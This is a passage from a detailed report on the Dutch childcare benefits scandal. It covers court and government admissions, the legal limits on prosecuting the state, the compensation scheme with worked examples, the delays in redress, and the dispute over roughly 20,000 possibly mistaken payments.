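| Chairman of UWV | October 2026 | Anyone who felt discriminated against | Discriminatory remarks by staff, but no discriminatory fines |

The court's apology was unusually specific. In its *Reflectierapport Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak* (2021), the Raad van State's judicial division traces how it accepted the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 until October 2019. The division's chairman, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, admits in Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* that the judges struggled with the strict line but took only half measures. One lesson they drew was to look more critically at whether the information a public body gives them is correct and complete.

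But the apology was for harshness. A day earlier, DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) had reported that the head of the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) called the court itself guilty of discrimination.

The district courts, which hear these disputes first, had reviewed their own cases that October. They found that people had withdrawn 21.2% of appeals before the hearing and another 5.1% at or after it, which shocked Schuurmans (2021), a law professor at Leiden University. Some may have withdrawn because the tax authority gave in, so the figures do not show how many gave up. But more than a quarter of these cases ended without a judgment, even though administrative courts pride themselves on being easy to use.

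### What families wanted besides an apology

In the Tweede Kamer, an MP read out statements in which affected children described what they had lost. One wrote that no sum of money could replace the rotten years. Another hoped one day to stop feeling that people doubted their honesty.

Other families needed more practical help. When the later parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy published its report in February 2024, its first witnesses, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, were still trying to get their children back from foster care. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) found that victims welcomed the report but had yet to see any tangible benefit.

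In *Herstel na de kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire*, the Ethics Institute at Utrecht University also treats repair as a moral process that involves more than settling the parents' material losses. The 2020 committee had said that the apologies had been made and it was time to put things right.

### The admission of institutional racism

On 30 May 2022 Marnix van Rij, the state secretary for the tax authority, acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority and its former benefits branch. He did so in a letter, published by the Ministry of Finance, that partly responded to PwC's findings about how officials selected income tax returns for checks.

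Software first picked out returns with suspicious features, such as amounts that did not match other records. A small group of analysts then decided by hand which ones needed a closer look, and until 2018 this could also put someone in FSV. Their manuals listed "nationalities with a striking pattern of expenses" as a fraud risk, along with gifts to churches that people with a migration background had entered in capital letters. Management had never approved the manuals, and PwC could not establish how far the analysts had followed them.

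In March 2022, Van Rij had called these passages discriminatory but not racist, because he saw no racial ideology in them. Two months later he adopted the human rights institute's broader definition of institutional racism, which covers ingrained procedures and habits that disadvantage people because of their origin, even if nobody intends it. He accepted that both the passages and the benefits branch's use of nationality met this definition. The AP had already fined the ministry for that use of nationality.

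Van Rij limited the admission's legal meaning. He wrote that racism had no definition in Dutch legislation and that discrimination would still have to be established for each case or group of similar cases. Missing records might make that impossible. One manual listed charities suspected of helping people claim false tax deductions. Many were mosques, but the list came from a criminal investigation into forged receipts, so he left open whether using it was justified.

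Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch Cabinet admits institutional racism at tax office* (2022) quotes him as saying that there was "absolutely no policy behind it" and that the manuals concerned only a number of employees. That may be true of the manuals, but not of the nationality indicator, which the tax authority built into its scoring model.

On the same day, the State's law firm, Pels Rijcken, wrote to the Hague Court of Appeal, which was considering whether to order a prosecution. The firm's letter, *Aanvulling t.b.v. beklagprocedure* (2022), argued that the admission did not amount to criminal discrimination. It called institutional racism a political and sociological concept, and said nobody had shown an intention to discriminate by race. It added that the State considered these forms of selection unacceptable.

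This position is consistent, since the most serious discrimination offence requires intent, but it meant the admission gave victims little they could use. When an MP asked for free legal help for victims of institutional racism who wanted damages, the Minister voor Rechtsbescherming (2022) replied the next day that the department concerned was primarily responsible for arranging compensation.

### Senior officials and missing information

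Personal consequences for senior officials are much harder to find. In his letter, Van Rij says that managers and employees met in small groups to discuss PwC's findings and what the organisation expected of them. He also announces bias training and team discussions about ethical dilemmas. These measures might prevent a repeat, but they do not hold anyone to account for what happened.

The committee criticised the ministries' handling of information more sharply. The House had repeatedly received answers that were incomplete, wrong or late, and the committee itself had to wait for documents. Ministries sometimes chose what to release with a legal or political outcome in mind. They also stretched an exception that lets them keep civil servants' "personal policy views" secret. The committee said the top official at each ministry shared responsibility for fixing this. After the cabinet fell,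 Rutte promised more openness.

### Why prosecutors saw no crime

The finance ministry filed a criminal complaint about its own tax authority on 19 May 2020. According to Nextens, a publisher for tax professionals, the ministry acted on the advice of Biemond, an independent lawyer who had studied the case after questions from parliament. The complaint concerned possible extortion and discrimination by officials in the course of their work between 2013 and 2017.

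Prosecutors rejected the criminal complaint of 19 May 2020 on 7 January 2021, eight days before the cabinet resigned. The Openbaar Ministerie's *Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (2021) explains their reasoning.

An official commits extortion by demanding money for the treasury that he knows is not owed. The offence does not cover stopping benefits, because the tax authority was then withholding money that the state owed to parents. Reclaiming benefits did involve demanding money, but the Council of State's strict rulings, which had hurt parents, later helped to protect the officials who enforced them. The court had approved full recovery, so officials had reason to think that parents owed the money.

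The prosecutors also considered whether officials had abused their authority to coerce parents, which would require them to have deliberately exceeded their powers. The benefits computer could stop a payment but not suspend it, and officials seem to have assumed that they were allowed to stop payments. No court had ruled otherwise before March 2017. In 2010 the Ombudsman had even accepted the suspension of payments to more than 1,700 parents over suspected fraud at a few agencies.

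Discrimination was harder to decide. Prosecutors looked at searches for benefit applicants with Ghanaian, Romanian and Bulgarian nationality and concluded that each made an indirect distinction by race. But under criminal law, a distinction counts as discrimination only if it aims to impair people's fundamental rights or could have that effect. They reasoned that the searches led only to checks, and they found no evidence that officials had assessed foreign nationals' benefits more strictly.

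The Bulgarian case shows why this argument is weak. The search produced 363 people, and officials asked 246 of them for evidence and stopped 77 benefits. Even if officials judged every file by the same standard, being selected for a check was a disadvantage under the all-or-nothing rule.

On the staff intranet that day, the finance ministry's top official welcomed the decision and said the case must have been on many employees' minds, according to SCO's *Nieuwsbrief reactie SG Financiën op besluit OM* (2021).

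### Why the state cannot be prosecuted

The prosecutors added that immunity would probably have stopped them anyway. They relied on three lines of case law:

- **Volkel (1994).** Prosecutors charged the state with polluting the ground at an air base. The Supreme Court ruled that this was impossible, because the state acts in the public interest and ministers answer to parliament for what it does.
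- **Pikmeer (1996 and 1998).** This case concerned a municipal manager and a polluted lake. The Supreme Court held that if a public body is immune, officials who direct its unlawful conduct share that immunity.
- **Otapan (2012).** Officials had understated the amount of asbestos on a ship. The Hague Court of Appeal found them immune too, because they were doing their job and believed they were serving the public interest.

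Officials could therefore still go to prison for stealing a parent's benefit, but not for wrongly stopping hundreds of benefits to fight fraud. In 2015 the Senate rejected a bill to end the immunity of public bodies, partly because it considered prosecuting the state incompatible with parliamentary control.

There is a good case for protecting junior officials who carry out a policy that ministers and judges support. The argument about parliament is weaker here, because ministers can't answer for the state without knowing what it is doing, and parliament needs accurate information to question them properly. The 2020 committee found that neither condition had been met.

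### The appeal court's ruling

Victims asked the Hague Court of Appeal to order a prosecution, but it refused on 13 July 2022. Van Rij and de Vries (2022) told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* that the court, unlike the prosecutors, saw a reasonable suspicion that the tax authority had committed occupational discrimination from November 2013 to 2019, while FSV was in use. A reasonable suspicion can justify an investigation but is not a finding of guilt.

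The court ruled that immunity blocked any prosecution, and nobody could appeal the ruling. According to the tax news site Taxence, the court also considered discrimination before 2016 too old to prosecute, and everything the tax authority had done to these complainants happened before then. The judges wrote that the authority had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. They still found no reason to depart from settled case law, because officials had worked in a political climate focused on fraud and the administrative courts had long backed their approach.

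The complainants were at a disadvantage in the procedure. According to a document published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), they did not have their complete tax files and so could not present all the facts. The State had its own lawyers, who invoked immunity but also told the court that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". In questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), MPs asked why the lawyers had not mentioned how many laws the tax authority had broken.

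A separate complaint, on behalf of 87 victims, named six current and former ministers and state secretaries: Snel, Wiebes, Asscher, Hoekstra, Tamara van Ark and Rutte. The Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid (2021) told parliament that people who have held these posts stand trial before the Supreme Court for offences committed in office. Only the government or the House of Representatives can order that prosecution. None of the six was prosecuted.

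Immunity does not protect the state from civil claims. Two district courts ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards people in the affair and was liable for their losses, as an MP and the state secretary discuss in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Leijten and De Vries, 2023).

### A different burden of proof

Parents had more success with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens). Dozens asked it to rule that the tax authority had discriminated against them because of their origin. The institute's *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* describes how hard this was for parents to prove, because the evidence of how officials had chosen them was in the tax authority's files.

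The College voor de Rechten van de Mens studied the Benefits Service's methods as a whole before judging individual complaints. Its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022) found that these methods had affected people of foreign origin considerably more often between 2014 and 2018. That finding was enough to presume indirect discrimination in each complaint, unless the Benefits Service could prove otherwise.

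Suppose a mother born in Morocco complains about a check in 2015. Normally, she would first have to produce facts suggesting that her origin had played a part. Under the presumption, the Benefits Service has to show, for instance, that a specific error in her application prompted the check, or that the method that selected her was sufficiently justified. If it has lost the records, their absence counts in her favour.

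By the 2024–25 parliamentary year, the institute, whose opinions are not binding, had found discrimination in all six cases that MPs cited. The MPs asked why the government was still contesting the other complaints. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the state secretary maintained that each complaint deserved its own defence. That is legally reasonable, because a presumption can be wrong in a particular case, but it also forces parents to argue again with the government that has already apologised to them.

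### The Venice Commission's verdict

In February 2021 parliament, through its speaker, asked the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, why the checks on government power had failed. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) summarises the answer, published that October. The commission called the failings serious and systemic and said they involved all branches of government, but it considered the Netherlands a well-functioning state whose rule-of-law mechanisms had eventually worked.

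Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021) calls the opinion evasive and too hesitant to tackle Dutch political customs. But it credits the commission with identifying weak parliamentary scrutiny, poor information within the bureaucracy and the need for constitutional review, which would let judges test laws against the constitution.

The commission's favourable conclusion fairly describes how the affair came out, since the Ombudsman, journalists, MPs and finally the courts exposed the tax authority's conduct, and the cabinet fell. It is much less convincing about how the system protected parents, because the judicial division took about eight years to abandon the all-or-nothing rule.

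## What does the compensation scheme for parents offer?

Recognised victims of the childcare benefits affair get back the benefit that the tax authority wrongly took from them, plus fixed supplements, and receive at least €30,000. Parents who lost more can claim their actual damages, usually based on a list of fixed amounts that starts at €500 for falling behind on bills. The government also cancels or pays off many of the victims' old debts, and municipalities help with problems such as housing and work. Children, former partners and bereaved relatives can receive money too.

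### How the scheme grew

The CAF 11 parents were the first to receive compensation, in late 2019, because the Donner committee had found institutional bias in their case. Rules adopted in August 2020 also covered comparable CAF cases. Parents harmed by the all-or-nothing rule or a wrongly applied fraud label had to use separate schemes.

In December 2020 the government announced the flat-rate payment of €30,000 to help parents faster. According to the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration's *Compensation scheme*, officials would first check only whether someone was a victim and work out the exact amount later. The decree behind the payment, Ministerie van Financiën's *Toeslagen. Besluit forfaitair bedrag en verruiming compensatieregeling (Catshuisregeling Kinderopvangtoeslag)* (2021), also extended the calculation used for victims of bias to victims of the all-or-nothing rule, under which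 a parent could lose a year's benefit over a missing signature. The ministry reasoned that both groups had suffered similar consequences.

The Benefits Redress Act (*Wet hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Wht) gave these arrangements a basis in law in November 2022. Schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives followed, on the grounds that the affair had hit whole families. The scheme for former partners fixed a problem in the 2021 decree, under which a couple received one payment and had to divide it, even if they had since separated.

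In 2025 the government started compensating people for similar treatment over rent benefit, healthcare benefit and the child-related budget. People qualify if officials refused them a payment plan or debt settlement because of a wrongful fraud label, or treated them with bias in a CAF investigation. Selection by the risk classification model alone does not qualify them. By the end of that year, about 4,800 people had received money because of the fraud label.

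### Who counts as a victim

Parents can qualify for childcare benefit compensation on three grounds:

- **Biased treatment.** Officials assumed from the start that the parent probably had no right to the benefit and gave her little or no chance to prove otherwise, as in the CAF 11 case.
- **Hardship.** Officials applied the rules too strictly, as they did under the all-or-nothing rule. A parent can qualify even if she did make a mistake.
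- **A wrongful fraud label.** Officials refused a payment plan because they had wrongly accused the parent of "intent or gross negligence".

Under the 2021 decree, parents claiming on the grounds of hardship or a fraud label had to have had at least €1,500 in benefits reclaimed or cut. There is no further requirement on the size of the loss, so a parent who lost €1,500 and one who lost €15,000 can both receive €30,000.

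### From registration to a decision

Parents could register until the end of 2023, and about 69,600 did. UHT, the Benefits Service's redress organisation, first gave each application a "light" test and paid €30,000 to parents whose applications passed. A personal case officer then carried out a full assessment, going through the records year by year and asking for the parent's own account. If the parent was a victim, the officer apologised on behalf of the government. An independent committee advised on planned rejections and disagreed with UHT in just over 3% of cases in 2025.

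The *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* counts 43,753 recognised victims at the end of 2025. Under the full assessment, parents receive the benefit itself plus 25% of the amount they lost, for material damage. They also receive €500 for distress for every half-year between the first negative letter and the assessment decision, so each year of delay in the assessment adds €1,000.

UHT pays the difference if the total exceeds €30,000, and the parent keeps the full flat-rate payment if it is lower. About 61% of victims had awards of €30,000 or less, and the average was €40,418.

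Parents who disagree with a decision can object, and an advisory committee looks at most of the disputes that UHT cannot settle. Nearly half of the objections closed by the end of 2025 ended without a formal decision, often because the two sides had settled. Where UHT did decide, parents fully or partly won in 37% of cases. Parents who still disagree after that decision can go to court.

### Old debts

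The government cancels parents' debts to public bodies that arose before 2021, because many parents would otherwise have had to hand their compensation straight to creditors. Parents do not have to apply. The relief excludes criminal penalties and debts caused by fraud or misuse. By the end of 2025, public bodies had cancelled about €1.06 billion, almost all of it owed to the tax authority and the Benefits Service (€514.5 million) or to DUO (€478.6 million).

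Parents have six months after recognition to submit private debts to Sociale Banken Nederland, an organisation of municipal credit banks. It pays arrears that arose and fell due between January 2006 and June 2021, but not normally the rest of a loan. If a parent borrowed €8,000 and was €1,200 behind, it would pay €1,200. By the end of 2025, it had paid €215.8 million to creditors and €5.4 million to parents who had already settled such debts themselves.

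Loans from relatives and friends qualify only if there is a court judgment or a notarial deed, which few people arrange before borrowing from someone they know. The government says it is often impossible to separate the arrears from the rest of such loans. Parents can still claim for the underlying loss, such as income they had to replace by borrowing.

### Help from the municipality

Municipalities offer support with finances, housing, care, family and work. The help has no fixed value because it depends on a plan they draw up with each family. A separate team supports recognised parents who moved abroad before the end of 2021. It can also pay reasonable travel and moving costs for those who want to return, but they have to find a home themselves.

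In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to amend the Benefits Redress Act. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that the bill sets out the steps and deadlines for municipal support and gives parents abroad the same terms as those in the Netherlands. Support would remain available until at least 2030, but people would have to request it by 31 August 2027, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Toeslagenaffaire* (2026). The bill follows an agreement between the finance ministry and the municipalities.

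### Children, former partners and bereaved relatives

Each child of a recognised victim receives a one-off payment of up to €10,000, depending on the child's age on 1 July 2023. The payment is meant as a boost and does not depend on what the child went through. Foster children and the children of a victim's current partner also qualify. UHT had paid 115,368 children by the end of 2025.

Former partners receive €10,000. They generally qualify if they had lived with the parent for at least a year when the tax authority wronged him or her, or if the benefit was for a child they had legally recognised. The couple must also have separated by a set date, usually the date of the parent's first compensation payment. Former partners have to apply, and can then also get debt relief and municipal support.

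Relatives of a child who died receive the amount the child would have received, and relatives of a parent who died can take over the parent's claim. Taking over a claim involves more work, because UHT has to establish who is entitled to the money and how far the parent's case had progressed.

### Claiming actual damages

If a parent also lost her job or home, the supplements may cover far less than she lost. She can then claim actual damages, and the route she takes affects the proof she needs and the amount she receives.

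The Committee for Actual Damages (CWS) examines each loss individually for evidence that the benefit problems caused it, and bases financial damages on the actual amount lost. Its framework includes lost income, replacement childcare and days off work (Commissie Werkelijke Schade, 2023). For distress, the framework combines several "building blocks", such as harm to the parent's reputation and the number of stressful years. The committee advises UHT, which makes the formal decision.

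Schadeherstel Toeslagen's *Aanmeldformulier* (2026) shows that new applicants now choose between two other routes. They can switch until they submit their losses. Relatives of a deceased parent could at first use only the committee, but the government told MPs in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer that it was considering wider access.

At the foundation SGH (*Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel*), a "listening writer" records the parent's story as a statement of facts, and a caseworker converts the events into amounts of compensation. In MijnHerstel ("My Recovery"), the government's online route since December 2025, parents enter their losses themselves or with a lawyer. By 22 February 2026, 2,790 parents had chosen SGH and 959 MijnHerstel, according to VNG's *presentatie bespreekuur schaderoutes 26 februari 2026* (2026).

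Both routes end in a settlement agreement and use the same amounts, set out in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Uniform Forfaitair Schadekader* (2025). They differ mainly in the evidence they use. SGH can accept the written story as proof of some events, while MijnHerstel relies more on explanations and documents for each item.

Neither route requires strict proof that the tax authority's actions caused the harm. Assessors accept the connection if the event plausibly happened, fits the parent's story and came at a logical point after those actions. For example, a parent who became permanently unfit for work does not need a medical report blaming the benefit debt. This is sensible, since few people could prove years later why they became ill. Parents who were wronged for only one or two years and had to repay less than €2,000 do not automatically qualify for this looser test and need written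 evidence of the connection.

Because the scheme is simple, its amounts take little account of how much each parent was harmed. A parent receives €2,500 for psychological harm, whether she slept badly or developed post-traumatic stress disorder. A parent who lost an owner-occupied home receives €5,000 a year for up to seven years, however much house prices rose. Full and permanent incapacity for work is compensated at €11,000 a year, also for up to seven years. The maximum of €77,000 may be far too little for someone who had to stop working at 35.

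Parents can also receive €2,500 for the feeling of discrimination. A parent doesn't have to show that officials discriminated against her, so getting this payment is much easier than winning a case at the human rights institute. But the government also pays without admitting discrimination in her case.

### When the fixed amounts are too low

The individual damage calculation, which was due to open in autumn 2026, is for parents whose losses far exceed the fixed amounts or are not on the list. Parents propose their own figure and explain how the benefit problems caused the loss. To qualify, they must have gone far enough through SGH or MijnHerstel to know that they are entitled to something, and they must not have signed a settlement.

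Submitting their own calculation is risky for parents. Schadeherstel Toeslagen's *Individuele schadeberekening* warns that assessors judge the cause more strictly and may award less than the fixed amounts. For example, a parent who could get €60,000 through MijnHerstel but believes she lost €150,000 cannot go back for the €60,000 once she submits her own calculation. The guide advises parents to talk to their lawyer first.

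The new route will absorb an earlier one in which the government negotiated individual settlements. By the start of 2026, 182 parents had settled that way, for a median of €74,480 after deductions. About two thirds of SGH's agreements after its pilot phase were for more than €60,000. These figures cannot show which route is more generous, because the parents who chose each one may have had very different losses.

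In September 2026 the Dutch government's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) described MijnHerstel as up to speed. But that month the government also told parliament that its target of offering every eligible parent a settlement by the end of 2027 was under pressure, according to its *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

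### One family's compensation

Take the mother who fell €500 short in each of three years and had to repay €30,000. Suppose she repaid it all, received her first negative letter in January 2014 and got her full assessment in January 2024. Leaving interest aside, her award would be:

- €30,000 for the benefit she lost;
- €7,500 for material damage (25%);
- €10,000 for distress (20 half-years at €500).

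That makes €47,500. She had already received the flat-rate payment, so UHT pays another €17,500.

She then claims actual damages through MijnHerstel. A bailiff had seized her car, her relationship had ended, and she had moved to a cheaper home with her two children. She had also lost a full-time job and been out of work for two years.

| Event | Fixed amount |
|---|---|
| Falling behind on bills | €500 |
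| Creditors taking action to collect | €1,500 |
| Seizure of her car | €2,000 |
| End of her relationship | €5,000 |
| Forced move | €6,500 |
| Psychological harm | €2,500 |
| Children going without basic things | €2,500 |
| Two years without her full-time job | €34,000 |
| Total | €54,500 |

The last item assumes the maximum of €17,000 a year. If she had worked half-time, she would get half as much. She needs documents to prove the lost work, but a declaration is enough to show that she fell behind on bills.

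UHT reduces the €54,500 by the damages she has already received. Ministerie van Financiën's *Handleiding MijnHerstel* (2025) lists both supplements (€7,500 and €10,000) among the deductions, so she gets €37,000 more. Altogether she receives €84,500, of which €30,000 is her own benefit returned to her.

A parent whose full assessment comes to less than the €30,000 flat-rate payment keeps the difference, but UHT subtracts it from any later damages. If the assessment comes to €23,000, for example, UHT subtracts €7,000.

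Each of the parent's children also gets up to €10,000, and her former partner gets €10,000 if he meets the conditions. If she still owed the tax authority €3,000 from 2019, it would normally cancel that debt.

### The algorithms that sort the applications

UHT also uses algorithms. The Algorithm Register's *KOT scheme* entry describes one that sorted applications for the light test into three groups, as victims, possible victims and probable non-victims. It used fixed criteria, including whether the person had received childcare benefit, how much the tax authority had reclaimed, and whether the person had been in a CAF-type investigation or had the fraud label. Some of this information had previously counted against parents but could help them get €30,000 under the scheme.

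The entry is unclear about which cases a person reviews. One passage states that an employee reviews every case, while another describes manual assessment for possible victims and probable non-victims. Under the second description, a computer could approve a payment but only a person could reject one, much as with the coronavirus grants for businesses.

That arrangement protects applicants from an automatic refusal, but not from a mistaken first result. According to the entry, some people received money they were not entitled to, while others waited longer because they were in an uncertain group. About 14,740 parents, roughly a third of all recognised victims, did not get recognition in the first test but got it in the full assessment. The figures do not show how many of these mistakes came from the algorithm and how many from staff.

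Other algorithms look for relatives who may qualify. For former partners, the software searches old benefit letters and partnership records, then checks the conditions. According to the Algorithm Register's *Former Spouse Allowance Scheme*, staff examine exceptional cases, such as those with missing information. The software checks ordinary cases every month, and internal auditors review a random 10%.

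The Algorithm Register's *Population-based child scheme* describes similar checks for children. Staff assess a file by hand if, for instance, an address is missing or the child has a legal representative. They also check random cases. Families can apply themselves if the software has missed a child.

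## Why has compensation taken so long, and has it reached the right people?

The Dutch government expected several thousand victims of the childcare benefits affair but has recognised about 44,000. It has nearly finished deciding who counts as a victim, but in 2026 about 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on their actual damages. Officials assess families one by one, and lawsuits over missed deadlines have taken up much of their time. In June 2026 *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 recipients of compensation were not really victims, because the tax authority had treated them properly. The Finance Ministry disputes this but refuses to reassess the files.

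### Totals and costs

Parents registered much faster than officials could assess them. The figures below come from the *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*. The last column includes people who withdrew from the full assessment.

| Date | Registered | Full assessment finished |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 31,325 | 1,607 |
| December 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 |
| December 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 |
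| December 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 |

By the end of 2025, UHT, the redress organisation, had recognised 63% of these people as victims. About 360 assessments were still unfinished, some because UHT could not reach the parent.

The awards from these assessments total about €1.8 billion. If there had been 5,000 victims, awards of the same average size would have cost about €200 million. The whole operation has a budget of €11.3 billion for 2020 to 2028, including roughly €7 billion for the years up to 2025. Besides these awards, the budget has to cover actual damages, cancelled debts, payments to children and former partners, and the equivalent of almost 1,900 full-time staff at UHT. The final cost may well be higher, because the ministry had temporarily removed €0.3 billion that it did not spend in 2025 but expected to need later.

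Compensating parents for their actual damages is the largest task left. Only 3,348 parents had received this compensation by the end of 2025. By June 2026, parents had submitted more than 20,000 claims, and the Ministerie van Financiën expected about 26,000 in total.

### Why the work goes so slowly

The €30,000 flat-rate payment hardly depended on how much a parent had lost, which gave people a strong reason to register. Registrations had passed 31,000 less than four months after the government announced it. The figures do not show how many people came forward because of the money, but few claims seem to have been obviously hopeless. Of almost 20,000 objections to UHT's decisions, 277 came from people who had no children or had not received childcare benefit, and most of the others needed proper examination.

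Parents also needed their files to argue their cases. UHT at first offered a "personal file" with nearly every document about all of someone's benefits. Compiling one took so long that most requests stayed in the queue, and in 2025 UHT replaced it with a smaller file. Staff still had to black out confidential details, which they did in 13,547 files that year. UHT tried giving lawyers files with less blacked out if they agreed to keep the contents confidential. It ended the trial because this saved little time and the lawyers could not always share what they read with their clients.

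Individual assessment was slowest at the Committee for Actual Damages. It issued about 550 opinions in 2025, while some 8,900 parents with older claims had not moved to another route. At that rate, the last of them would have waited about sixteen years, and the ministry estimated ten to twenty.

A parent whose decision is late can send UHT a formal notice and then ask a court to set a new deadline, with a penalty for every day that UHT misses it. By the end of 2025, UHT had dealt with 50,524 notices and paid €59 million in penalties. Parents had filed almost 24,000 appeals over late decisions, and the courts had upheld about 18,700 of them. Engwirda (2025), in an article for tax lawyers, describes a vicious circle in which UHT falls further behind because handling the notices, objections and appeals takes time.

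Some parents appealed as many as four times over a single objection, because one file can involve several partial decisions. Each appeal could bring them up to €15,000. Advocatie reports concern that this was misuse. Some of the appeals may have been, but most succeeded because UHT was late.

More staff would have helped, but UHT could not find enough senior lawyers. It hired an outside firm to handle objections, but an evaluation found that computer problems and difficult handovers had cancelled out any gain in speed.

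### Deadlines without penalties

In June 2026 the Council of State (Raad van State) set the penalty for late decisions on actual damages at zero for a year. It confirmed this in two rulings on 2 December, which it explains in *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026).

The judges had asked the Benefits Service for new information, but it could not tell them how long a claim generally takes. About 16,000 parents were waiting, and in mid-August the Service was working on 2,770 of their claims. A fourth route, the individual damage calculation, had opened in late September, but it was still unclear how it would work.

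The court concluded that it could not set a realistic general deadline, so it applied the two-week deadline in the law, knowing that the Service would not meet it. Until 3 June 2027, the Service pays no penalty for missing that deadline. A judge can set a different one if the Service can say when it expects to decide a particular claim. Late decisions on *objections* to an earlier damages decision still carry a penalty of €100 a day, up to €15,000, but only after the Service has had another 60 weeks.

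Penalties are supposed to make the government decide faster. The Council of State is certain that they will not do so at present, and even calls them counterproductive. It admits that its approach is hard to reconcile with parents' right to effective legal protection, so it will review the matter again after June 2027.

The Central Netherlands District Court had refused to follow the June ruling. On 27 July it held that a penalty can still work if the deadline is not unrealistically short, and gave the Service 118 weeks from the day it receives a claim (Rechtspraak case digest, 2026). The Gelderland court also kept imposing penalties. The courts reasoned that without a penalty, parents whose decision is overdue have no way to make the Service decide (Nieuws.nl, *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken*, 2026).

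If a parent claimed on 1 April 2025, the Central Netherlands approach would give the Service until 6 July 2027 to decide, after which it would start to owe her money. Under the Council of State's approach, she can get an order for a decision within two weeks, but everyone expects the Service to ignore it without owing her anything.

The Council of State probably has the better argument on speed. Years of penalties did not clear the backlog, and as long as the number of staff is fixed, an order to handle one parent's case sooner delays another's. But the Service avoided a realistic deadline because it could not say how long its work takes, and it now has little financial reason to find out. The district courts' approach at least gives it a date to plan for.

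### The backlog at SGH

Most parents who can choose between the two main routes for actual damages pick SGH, Princess Laurentien's foundation. The plan for 2025 allowed for 14,000 settlements through SGH, but it completed just over 1,300. The target for 2026 was 4,620.

In September 2026, SGH was closing about 300 cases a month. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary, told parliament that it needed to close at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At September's rate, SGH would close about 4,500 cases in the fifteen months from October, compared with about 10,100 at the required rate.

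Palmen set up a taskforce to increase SGH's capacity and shorten its procedure. She was also worried about roughly a thousand parents who had registered with SGH but seen no further steps, and about lawyers who take on many files at once. Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), cited a *Trouw* report that parents waited 180 days before SGH took up their claim.

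Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the ministry had hoped more parents would use its own online route, MijnHerstel. Parents can get an offer there within a month, compared with about three months at SGH, yet four in five choose SGH. After what happened to them, many may prefer to tell their story to a person outside the government. MijnHerstel had also settled few cases. By early July, about 75 of the more than 500 parents it had dealt with had signed an agreement.

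The target seems to have become easier. In July the ministry aimed to compensate all parents financially by the end of 2027. In the September reports, the aim was to have made an offer to everyone entitled to extra compensation. MPs debating the delay in October were irritated, and Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government was still expected to miss the deadline.

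### Did 20,000 people receive money by mistake?

*NRC* based its finding on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises it in English. Flat-rate payments of €30,000 to each of 20,000 people come to at least €600 million.

The dispute is about letters asking parents for evidence. The tax authority stopped many parents' benefits because, according to its records, they had not replied to one. When these parents later applied for compensation, many told UHT they had never received a letter. If UHT had no copy, it assumed the tax authority had stopped the benefit without giving them a chance to respond, and recognised them as victims of bias.

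But there was a database of the letters the tax authority had sent, including requests for evidence and reminders (*NL Times* calls them "stop letters"). On 6 February 2026, the ministry told parliament that the government's audit service had examined the database and concluded it was reliable. *NRC*'s sources said officials had warned about such records from the start, and that successive state secretaries knew of them and blocked their use.

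The ministry gives a different account. In answers to MPs, Eerenberg (2026), another state secretary at Finance, wrote that officials handling files by hand in the CAF cases had kept no central record of letters. People then assumed the records were incomplete everywhere, including those for the largely automated mailings. In 2020 the government therefore chose to put the parent's story first, with broad support in parliament. Staff did raise doubts, but Eerenberg wrote that UHT received its first concrete tip about a usable database in the summer of 2024. UHT then waited for the audit, and meanwhile recognised another 3,411 victims in 2025.

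Palmen called *NRC*'s account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied, and that UHT often had several reasons for recognising someone. UHT looked at five signs of bias, including a request for too many documents and a refusal over the slightest irregularity. To find out who qualified only because of a missing letter, it would have to repeat every full assessment, including the conversation with the parent. She refuses to do that because it would cause great unrest and more delay.

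This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 20,000, which does not come from a recount of the files, but not to doubt that the problem is large. UHT recognised about 34,000 parents as victims of bias in at least one year, so a figure of around 20,000 is possible. The argument about replies is also weaker than it sounds, because Eerenberg elsewhere describes the database as recording the responses that the tax authority received, and a reply could have gone missing before anyone registered it.

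The government has used the database in eight civil cases, and in all eight UHT had compensated a parent for a missing letter although the database contained one. People who sue are not typical of all victims, so we can't tell from these cases how common this was. In one case, a family had received €718,250: €430,250 for the mother, more than €260,000 for the father and €28,000 for three children. The children then sued for more. On 24 June 2026 the Central Netherlands District Court accepted the letter records as evidence and found that the children had not shown that the state acted unlawfully. It did not rule on whether the mother should have counted as a victim.

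### Paying too many or refusing too many

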